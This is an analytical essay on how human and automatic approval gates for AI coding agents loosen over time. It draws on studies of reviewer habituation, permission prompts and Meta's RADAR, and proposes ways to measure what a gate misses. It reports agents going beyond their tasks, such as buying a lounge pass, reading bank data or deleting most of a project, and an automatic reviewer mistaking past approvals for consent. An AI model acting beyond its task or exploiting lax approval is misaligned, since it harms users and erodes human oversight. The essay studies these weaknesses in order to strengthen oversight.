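The reviewers' trust may have been justified. The agents received updates during 2025, and a reviewer who has seen 50 sound changes from an agent has some grounds to expect another. Yu and colleagues point out that the typical pull request didn't get smaller, so later ones were probably no easier to review, but an agent can write changes of the same size with fewer errors. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's decisions and found that approval rose with the number of reviews the person had written, but hardly with the date. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. However,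 each person's review count rises over time, and the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

The evidence for workload as a cause is that the median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is spent waiting, not reading, so the increase suggests that reviewers had longer queues. An overloaded reviewer may approve a change to clear it from the queue, much as a queue rule loosens a threshold. But longer waits were not reliably linked to approval in the data.

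Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, a weaker response to something that keeps recurring, and think workload probably makes it worse. Their main argument is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about 0.5 fewer line comments per review, while those with steady approval rates wrote about as many as before. They argue that a reviewer who had merely come to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely.

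This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments reflects how many problems a reviewer reports, not how much attention the reviewer pays. Better code leaves less to comment on, and a reviewer who approves a change usually has fewer objections than one who asks for corrections. All three explanations therefore predict fewer comments alongside more approvals.

The study's main gap is that it did not measure code quality, for example by tracking the share of approved changes that engineers later undid or repaired. A rising share would have suggested that reviewers were approving more out of habit or overload, and a falling share that their trust was justified. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval trend alongside later defects, which would fill this gap. They also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

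### Permission prompts

Coding agents have also created a much faster kind of human approval. Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, it can show the user a prompt and wait for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share is over 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of continuous work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

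Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Some of the extra trust seems deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

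An experiment, unlike usage data, can hold the danger fixed. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

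Habituation would produce that fall, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly throughout. But most of the failure was there before habit could develop, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them. Anthropic was also using the result to argue for its own automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Careful users on their own machines would probably do better, but the experiment did not test them.

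In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which may be exactly right if 97% of the commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. People seem able to read and object when a request comes once and covers a whole task, so part of the problem may be that permission prompts are too frequent and trivial.

But cutting the number of prompts doesn't always help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

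| How the assistant got permission | Average number of prompts | Share of out-of-task actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model approved some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person set standing rules first | 10.9 | 67% |

The people who got the most prompts were the strictest. Those who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. People in this group had approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 out-of-task actions the assistant carried out. Fatigue can't explain this pattern. Perhaps people who had set rules felt protected by them, though Yan's experiment doesn't test that, and the groups saw somewhat different selections of prompts. Many of the actions were also fairly harmless. For example, all 31 people in this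 group who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

### What developers say, and what went wrong

Developers' own accounts suggest that they ration their attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped worrying after many similar requests. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, described reading nothing and shipping whatever worked.

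Reviewers short of time can sensibly skim requests to read files and study requests to delete them, provided they can tell which requests are dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they can. It analyses 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside the script run. One user switched off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

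People who report damage are not a random sample of users, so these counts can't show how often approval fails. They also understate unnoticed harm. Among reports that recorded whether and when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers had to report the cases users were unaware of, which mostly involved silently stolen credentials.

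People who review code carefully do not necessarily review other agent actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance. A company that judged its oversight by its code reviews could therefore miss much weaker review of other agent actions.

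Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These self-reports come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether anyone's habits had changed.

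### Rare things are easy to miss

Most changes and commands are harmless, and psychologists have found that people often miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simple imitation of baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. They had learned that "no tool" was nearly always the right answer, so they stopped searching in less time than it usually takes to find one.

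Later researchers found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists have missed as many as 30% of targets and baggage screeners as many as 95%. Attention may also drift during a search, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links the misses to people thinking about something else.

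The ten-band company's human reviewers face similar odds. With three bands open, the gate sends them 700 changes a week, of which about ten, or 1.5%, would cause harm. Reviewers who missed 7% of these would let through about 0.7 harmful changes a week, and reviewers who missed 30% would let through about three. The automatic approvals let through 0.07 a week. Reading code differs from searching a picture, so these figures are only an illustration. But a company that monitored only its automatic threshold could overlook most of the harm.

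People can also become stricter when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers dots ranging from clearly purple to clearly blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, volunteers started to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple, even when the researchers had warned them about the effect. In another experiment, volunteers decided which research proposals an ethics committee should allow. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A code reviewer who behaved like this would become stricter as agents improved.

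The two effects point in opposite directions largely because of feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online experiment in which volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, a low rate of disease made them less willing to call a lesion diseased. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and reversed slightly, though the reversal could be chance. Both conditions used the same kind of picture, so the difference between searching a cluttered scene and judging a single object can't fully explain why the two effects point in opposite directions.

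People learn from feedback that targets have become rare and that "no" is usually right. Without it, they have only their own recent answers to go by. According to *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who missed rare fake IDs, people may treat a long run of "no" answers as a sign that their category is too narrow, and widen it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that feedback can determine the direction of the prevalence effect when people don't know beforehand how common the targets are.

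Code reviewers get lopsided feedback. Nothing bad happens after most approvals, which seems to confirm that they were right, but nothing bad may happen for months after a false approval either. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people who were falsely told that they had missed some targets then found more of the real ones. Reviewers are in the reverse position, because their real misses look like correct decisions. That should lead them to miss more, as in the baggage experiment, although this is an inference from searching pictures to reviewing code.

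The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly, but neither helped. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms.

### When success makes an organisation bolder

A new reviewer can correct a colleague's bad habits, but not if the whole organisation has adopted the looser standard. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on a cold morning in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

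Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, ask what NASA had learned from 24 successful shuttle flights. Engineers add safety margins because they don't know exactly how much they need. Each success suggests that some of the margin is unnecessary, so managers trim a little to save time or money, and trim again if nothing goes wrong. Each cut is a reasonable experiment, but the cutting may stop only when something breaks. An approval rule that loosens after clean runs and never tightens has the same fault.

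In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) traces how engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. They had designed the joint so that hot gas would not harm the O-rings, but one came back eroded from the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had enough margin and accepted the risk. When later flights brought back more damage, they analysed it again and widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The engineers followed NASA's procedures and hid nothing, and each decision rested on the one before, as when a gate compares every new version with the last one it approved.

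Both accounts start from a disaster, so they can't show how often the same process ends well. Engineers often relax margins that really are too wide, but those cases don't become the subject of books. In the O-ring case, though, the damage showed that the joint was not working as its designers had intended, and the organisation counted these near misses as successful flights.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested for this mistake in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. People read about a manager who had made several questionable decisions on an unmanned space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, escaped disaster only by luck in another, and failed in a third. Readers rated the lucky manager nearly as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another task, people who knew of earlier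 near misses were more willing to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that near misses can make people more careful if the description stresses how close the disaster came.

An approval gate's records usually don't include near misses. Suppose that for every harm at the ten-band company there are ten near misses, such as a faulty change that an engineer happens to withdraw just before it would have deleted customer data. With three bands open, the company has a 76% chance of a month without harm, but only about a 5% chance of a month without either a harm or a near miss. Its monthly rule would treat most months with near misses as clean and loosen the gate after them. If the company recorded near misses, it would have eleven times as many events to learn from, and most of them would have done little damage.

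### How human approvals enter automatic gates

When a reviewer's attention lapses, their approval threshold can stay looser afterward, because software often turns one approval into a permanent rule. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex asks to replace one word in one file. The user can approve this edit once or choose not to be asked again about the editing command, and that command can change any file the user has permission to change.

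*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent systems and points out that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do. None of the systems had a principled way to narrow it again, so even rare clicks add up. If a user chooses "always allow" on just 2% of prompts, a type of command that comes up 100 times has an 87% chance of becoming permanently allowed.

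The rules people set are often very broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any script, which is nearly the same. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automatic reviewer sets aside the broadest rules while it is running, because otherwise it would never see the commands that could do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force.

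Some researchers have also built systems that learn from a person's past decisions which requests to approve or when to ask. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure, so developers shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

A model trained on approvals estimates the chance that a person would approve a case, not the chance that the case would cause harm. A gate that relies on this estimate can miss more dangerous cases than the reviewers did. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so they caught about one in seven. If they were about equally careless with every kind of dangerous command, an accurate model of their decisions would give each one an 86% chance of approval. A gate that approves whatever a person would probably approve would then let all of them through.

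The usual check, which measures how often such a model agrees with users, would not reveal this, because users approve 97% of prompts and a model that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. If the developers then added the model's own approvals to the training data as examples of what users want, retraining would reinforce the error, as it does in a spam filter that counts users' silence as approval.

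Past approvals can mislead even a model that judges danger well. Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but mistaken something in the session for consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

Approvals can also loosen a gate by changing the records used to tune it. Meta requires a low number of human rejections, among other conditions, before a runbook's changes can skip human review. If reviewers stop objecting, the runbook's record improves even if the changes are no safer.

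## Meta's automated code review, a threshold loosened on outcome data

Meta's RADAR is the best-documented large case of a company loosening an approval gate and publishing the results. Meta loosened one of RADAR's thresholds from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report that safety did not suffer. Their figures are impressive, but they cover all the changes RADAR has reviewed and don't separate out those that the looser threshold let in.

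### More code than reviewers can read

Over one year, the amount of code in the average change at Meta grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, which implies about three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes. Reviewers didn't keep up. The share of changes they reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

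Other companies have the same problem. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes merged each day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. In a survey sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

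### How a change gets through

RADAR's requirements depend on who or what wrote the change.

| Source of the change | Default risk threshold | Review by a language model | What Meta checks about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that always makes the same kind of edit | None | No | The script, once |
| A script that uses a language model | P20 | Yes | The script's configuration |
| A runbook | P20, or P50 with a strong record | Yes | The past 60 days of results |
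| A person | P5 | Yes | The author's role and experience |

The language model sorts the parts of a change into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It approves the change only if every part falls in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Fixed checks exclude some code, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law. A change that fails any layer goes to a human reviewer. Approved changes from automated sources wait a set time before merging so that a person can still reject them.

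Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds. One has loosened its threshold for automated changes so much that the risk score has practically no effect, and it relies on the language model instead.

### Where a good record loosens the gate

Past results affect RADAR most directly through the runbooks. A runbook with 60 days of good results can qualify for the P50 threshold and a higher daily limit. The limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes a day.

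The higher limit can matter more than the looser threshold. Suppose a runbook merges ten changes a day for 60 days, and one change in 1,000 causes an incident. It has a 55% chance of causing no incidents in those 600 changes. If it then merged 2,000 changes a day, it would cause about two incidents a day.

Meta would probably stop such a runbook quickly, because one incident ends the clean record. Meta can also pause a use of RADAR after an incident or block a runbook permanently. These safeguards work less well for faults that nobody notices or traces to the runbook.

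The move from P25 to P50 was a human decision rather than the output of a formula. Adams and colleagues say that Meta monitors RADAR's results and tunes the thresholds, and that a company can start with cautious thresholds and relax them step by step "as operational confidence grows".

### What the published figures can show

| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Changes RADAR reviewed | 535,290 |
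| Changes RADAR merged | 331,720 |
| Approval rate after the move to P50 | 60.31% |
| Reverts among reviewed changes | One third of the rate for other changes |
| Production incidents among reviewed changes | One fiftieth of the rate for other changes |

Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold increased automation "without degrading safety". They also say that the comparison is observational and not a causal estimate, which fits the evidence better than their conclusion does.

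The paper gives no approval rate from before the move, so the size of the increase is unknown. Over the whole period, RADAR merged 62% of the changes it reviewed, slightly more than the 60.31% it approved after the move. The two percentages may have different denominators, but 60.31% on its own is not evidence of a rise. The paper also doesn't specify which sources of changes had the P25 threshold.

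RADAR selects changes for low risk, so comparing them with other changes is lopsided by design. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* gives an idea of how much difference selection makes. When its baseline model ranked changes by risk, the safer half caused severe faults at less than a fifth of the riskier half's rate. With the paper's best model, the figure was about an eighth. All of those changes had gone through Meta's ordinary process, so the difference came from how they were sorted rather than how they were reviewed.

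RADAR's one fiftieth is much lower than an eighth, so the risk score alone probably doesn't explain it. But the language model and the fixed checks also select safe kinds of change, such as deleting unused code. Adams and colleagues report statistical tests showing that the differences in reverts and incidents are very unlikely to be due to chance, but those tests don't address whether the differences come from selecting safer changes.

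Pooling the periods before and after the move hides its effect. Suppose the ten-band company opens bands 4 and 5 to automatic approval, and the changes its gate turns down go live after human review at the harm rates in the table. Expected harm from automatic approvals rises from 0.07 to 0.31 a week, and a change in the new bands is about five times as likely to cause harm as one in the old bands. But if the company pools equal periods from before and after, its automatically approved changes still cause harm at only one thirty-fifth of the rate of the changes sent to human review. The move also makes the comparison group look worse, because removing bands 4 and 5, the safest changes in the human queue, raises the queue's harm rate from 1.5% to 2%.

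Adams and colleagues calculate RADAR's revert and incident rates over all the changes it reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. If only merged changes could add to RADAR's count of harm, its rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. Its revert rate would then be slightly over half the rate for other changes, and its incident rate about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, if the rates for those changes stayed the same.

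Adams and colleagues acknowledge other threats to validity. Meta may have changed the risk model, the validation rules or the sources it admitted at about the same time as the threshold. Engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a harmless change as a precaution. When several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident.

The pooled figures limit how dangerous the newly admitted changes can be. If those changes made up a tenth of the total and caused all of RADAR's incidents, their incident rate would be a fifth of the rate for other changes. The limit is much weaker for reverts, where the same calculation allows a rate more than three times that of other changes. Even a rate below that of other changes could be higher than the owners meant to accept without human review.

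### The case for loosening anyway

Meta had good reasons to expect the looser threshold to work. It had already used risk scores to relax its code freezes, the periods when it blocks most changes to avoid outages. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial test on past changes. The old method, freezing sensitive files chosen by experts, would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. A model that scored each change would have caught 60.8% of them while holding back the same number of changes.

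Meta then used the model over a winter holiday period, holding back 16% of changes. Developers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year, but outages fell by 52%, so outages per merged change fell by about two thirds. Other improvements between the two years may explain part of the fall. But the comparison avoids the selection problem because it uses total outages in each period, rather than comparing outages caused by safe and risky changes. Adams and colleagues give no such total for RADAR.

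Meta also has better data than a lender or a spam filter. Changes that RADAR turns down go to human reviewers, and many of those changes still merge, so Meta can learn how often they cause incidents. But because a person has reviewed these changes, their outcomes don't show how often they would cause incidents without that review.

According to a footnote, experts examined all of the incidents, and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means that a reviewer would have missed those faults too. If so, it is the most direct evidence in RADAR's favour, although experts who know how a fault went undetected may find it hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed. The footnote covers only incidents, not reverts.

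A strict threshold also has drawbacks. Reviewers have to divide their time between easy changes and risky ones, and a reviewer with a long queue may skim both. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes spend 35% less time in review than human-reviewed ones. They also report that the median time to close a change is "over 330%" lower, which is literally impossible. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets this as 3.3 times as fast, or a reduction of about 70%. RADAR's changes are probably faster partly because they are simpler. But if RADAR frees reviewers to study risky changes more carefully, loosening its threshold could reduce the total harm from Meta's code changes, even if the newly approved ones cause slightly more.

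### The numbers that would settle it

Meta could settle most of the question by publishing four sets of figures:

- how many changes between P25 and P50 RADAR has approved since the move, and how many of them caused incidents or needed reverting
- the same counts for changes in that range that people reviewed
- the same counts for changes below P25, before and after the move, to reveal the effect of anything else that changed
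- the highest rate of harm Meta was willing to accept in the new range.

Without the last figure, a rise in harm could be either permissive drift or a deliberate decision.

For a fair comparison, Meta would have to choose at random which changes between P25 and P50 still go to a person. It has run similar experiments. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta. Some got an extra recommended reviewer and a warning before merging. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk cut-off rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured predicted risk, not incidents, but it shows that Meta can randomly assign different kinds of review on a large scale.

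A trial could detect a rise in reverts much sooner than a rise in incidents. If engineers reverted 1% of human-reviewed changes in this range, a trial would need about 43,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2%. RADAR has reviewed more than 25,000 changes in a day. If incidents occurred once in 50,000 changes, detecting even a doubling would take more than a million changes in each group.

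### Similar gates elsewhere

Meta's approach is already spreading. In May 2026, the developers of PyTorch (2026), a widely used machine-learning library, announced an open-source version of RADAR. They wrote that RADAR's approvals inside Meta "are good" but gave no figures. They said they intended only to speed up changes that were already easy to review, not to relax their standard for accepting changes. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system now approves changes from PyTorch's own maintainers, whereas RADAR excludes open-source code.

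The team behind Claude Code has set a clearer limit. Wang explains that the team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. A classifier decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals, and changes to some parts of the code always need at least one. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The limit also applies to average harm rather than marginal harm.

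Smaller companies have less evidence. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports that an AI system at Customer.io, a marketing-software company, approved 500 changes with no production incidents. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with an incident rate as high as about 0.6%. The time to merge a change fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, so the company could see the benefit long before it had enough data to measure the risk.

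At Vercel, a web-hosting company, 58% of changes to the largest code repository merge without human review. According to Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, a person always reviews changes to payments, security and other sensitive areas. For the rest, a language model looks for evidence of risk and labels the change low-risk if it finds none. RADAR's language model, by contrast, can approve a change only if it places every part of the change in a safe category.

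## Finding out what the gate gets wrong

Meta could get most of the missing figures from its own records, but many owners would have to collect theirs. They need to know how rejected cases would have turned out, and how much harm among approved cases went unnoticed. Most ways of finding out either cause some extra harm or take some of the reviewers' time.

### Releasing rejected cases at random

Random release means approving a small random share of the cases the gate would reject, to see their outcomes. When the gate is about to reject a case, the software approves it anyway with a known probability q. It records q, the risk score and the decision the gate would have made. Each released case stands for 1/q similar ones, so its outcome gets a weight of 1/q.

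In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains why Stripe started doing this. A year after the company began using a model to block payments, a retrained version did much worse, both in tests and in use. The main cause was that the old model's blocking had changed the data the new one learned from. Fraudsters had also adapted, but not enough to explain the drop.

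In Manapat's invented example, a gate receives a million payments and would block 100,000 of them. It releases 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the gate would block, so the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000. The gate's usual rule also lets through another 10,000 frauds, so it would catch about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

The company can also calculate how far chance might move this estimate. Each case that would have caused harm adds (1 − q)/q to the variance of the estimated total. Here the variance is 80,000 × 19, or 1.52 million, so the typical error is its square root, about 1,230 frauds, which is only 1.5% of the total.

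Random release works less well for the ten-band company, which has far fewer cases. Releasing 5% of its rejected changes would cause about 0.5 harms a week, seven times as many as its ordinary approvals cause. Half of that harm would come from band 10, which the company does not intend to open. The company would do better to release many changes from band 4 and very few from the riskier bands.

| | Release 5% of all rejected changes | Release 50% of band 4 and 1% of bands 5 to 10 |
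|---|---|---|
| Changes released per week | 35 | 56 |
| Released changes from band 4 | 5 | 50 |
| Expected harms per week | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Chance of at least one harm from band 4 in a year | 19% | 88% |

The second plan provides ten times as much evidence about band 4 and causes less than a third of the harm, but the company learns less about bands 5 to 10. Approving everything in those bands would cause about 524 harms a year, and the typical error in the company's estimate of that number rises from 100 to 228.

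Stripe also releases a smaller share of payments as the score rises. Manapat compares this to a monthly budget for deliberately allowing fraud, which the company should spend mostly on payments near the threshold, where it is least certain. But if Stripe releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment gets a weight of 10,000. Stripe's 90-day chart of model performance jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

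Repeated attempts are another problem, because a fraudster whose payment has a 5% chance of release has a 40% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. Manapat's solution is to make one random decision for the whole checkout session. The payment company Adyen never releases payments that it has refused several times in a row. Adyen's *Control traffic* explains that it also excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments from high-risk countries and anything on a merchant's block or trust list. These exclusions limit the damage, but Adyen learns nothing about the excluded payments this way.

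### Why a fixed threshold can't do the same

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that giving every kind of case some chance of approval can allow a gate to learn the best rule when it would otherwise never find it. Without that chance, a gate that starts too strict can stay too strict, because many learning methods change their rule only after mistakes on the training data.

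In one example, a new bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It first lends only to people above a cut-off credit score, then learns a new lending rule from the results. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the new rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank collected.

If every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan, the bank can use the same records to estimate how well any number of new rules would do. For each rule, it takes the loans that the rule would also make and divides each one's gain or loss by the borrower's original chance of approval. One policy in the paper avoids turning away good applicants at random by approving everyone who looks good enough and giving the others a chance that shrinks as they look riskier.

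Kilbertus and colleagues tested such policies on parole decisions, using criminal records from Florida. The randomised policies did slightly worse than fixed thresholds at first, but after 100 of the 200 rounds their cumulative results were better. The test was only a simulation, and the records probably have selective labels.

The proof about fixed thresholds concerns gates that start too strict, but random release also guards against permissive drift. It lets the tuner measure harm in the next band before opening it, instead of estimating that harm from safer bands.

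### When release is too costly or too dangerous

Some companies try to get more out of a small random sample. In *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection*, Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on tens of millions of non-random records from Booking.com, then finished training it on a small random sample with known outcomes. The model needed noticeably fewer known outcomes than a standard one to reach similar accuracy.

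Others infer the missing outcomes. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 2.06 million approved eBay payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. They trained a fraud-blocking policy on both, using the newest risk scores to judge its decisions on the blocked payments. At the same levels of fraud caught, it was 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points more precise than a policy trained only on approved payments. But the blocked payments still have no outcomes, so this test can't show whether the policy judges them correctly. Qu and colleagues warn against treating the policy's inferences as true labels.

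Assuming that every block was right is worse. In an experiment in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a fraud team that learns from labels based on this assumption believes it wrongly flags 5% of legitimate cases, but the true rate is much higher.

Random release is unacceptable when one false approval could do severe or irreversible harm. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to release defendants by a coin flip. Product or regulatory constraints often rule out random release in financial systems, according to *Virtual Control Group* (2022). A software company can run blocked changes in a test environment instead, but it will find only the faults that show up there.

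### Blind second review

Random release can't reveal harm that nobody noticed in approved cases. To find it, the company can have a second reviewer judge a random sample of approved cases without seeing their scores or the first verdicts. Mixing in some rejected cases keeps the reviewer from assuming that a colleague approved every case.

The sample has to include cases that don't look suspicious. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated how insurers choose claims to investigate. Their results suggest that an insurer using a common method can fail to learn the true fraud probabilities no matter how many claims it investigates, while one using a randomised method does learn them.

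Suppose the ten-band company wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate of harmful changes in band 3 doubles, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs a sample that would normally contain about nine harmful changes, and should raise the alarm if it finds 15 or more. At band 3's normal rate of 0.04%, it would have to review about 22,700 changes.

The company can shorten the wait by counting near misses and by sampling more changes from just inside the threshold. If it reviews 60 approved changes a week, split evenly across the three bands, 20 come from band 3. It could instead review 50 from band 3 and five from each of the other two, weighting each band 3 change by 2 and each of the others by 20.

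| What the reviewers count in band 3 | Changes needed | Time at 20 a week | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 22,700 | 22 years | 9 years |
| Harmful changes and near misses, at ten near misses per harm | 2,060 | 2 years | 41 weeks |

These figures assume the second reviewer is always right, but *Virtual Control Group* calls manual labelling of fraud "extremely noisy". If the reviewer misses half of the faults, the company has to review twice as many changes. False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. Among 10,000 changes from band 3, about four would cause harm, but a reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes would flag about 100. The company therefore has to confirm each finding, for example by reproducing the fault in a test.

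Old reviews also need an allowance for changes since then. Deng gives the minimum number of checks, all without errors, that can support a claim that the current error rate is at most α:

n = log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ)).

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong and ρ is the allowance for a rise in risk since the checks. With α at 2% and δ at 5%, the company needs 149 clean checks if ρ is zero and 299 if ρ is 1%. If ρ is as large as α, no number of checks is enough.

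The results can also depend heavily on which payments happen to be sampled. Deng repeated one simulation on the same European card payments with ten random samples, and the share of payments that the method could automate ranged from about 33% to 96%. Among the automatically approved payments, the fraud rate was about three times as high by value as by number. A company that cares about losses should therefore also sample large payments more heavily.

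### Planted test cases

A company can test its reviewers directly by planting cases whose right answer it knows, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Airports do this too, because screeners rarely see a real weapon. Many airports use a system that projects pre-recorded threats onto X-ray images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Screeners get a message when they have found a planted threat, missed one or raised an alarm where the system had planted nothing (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

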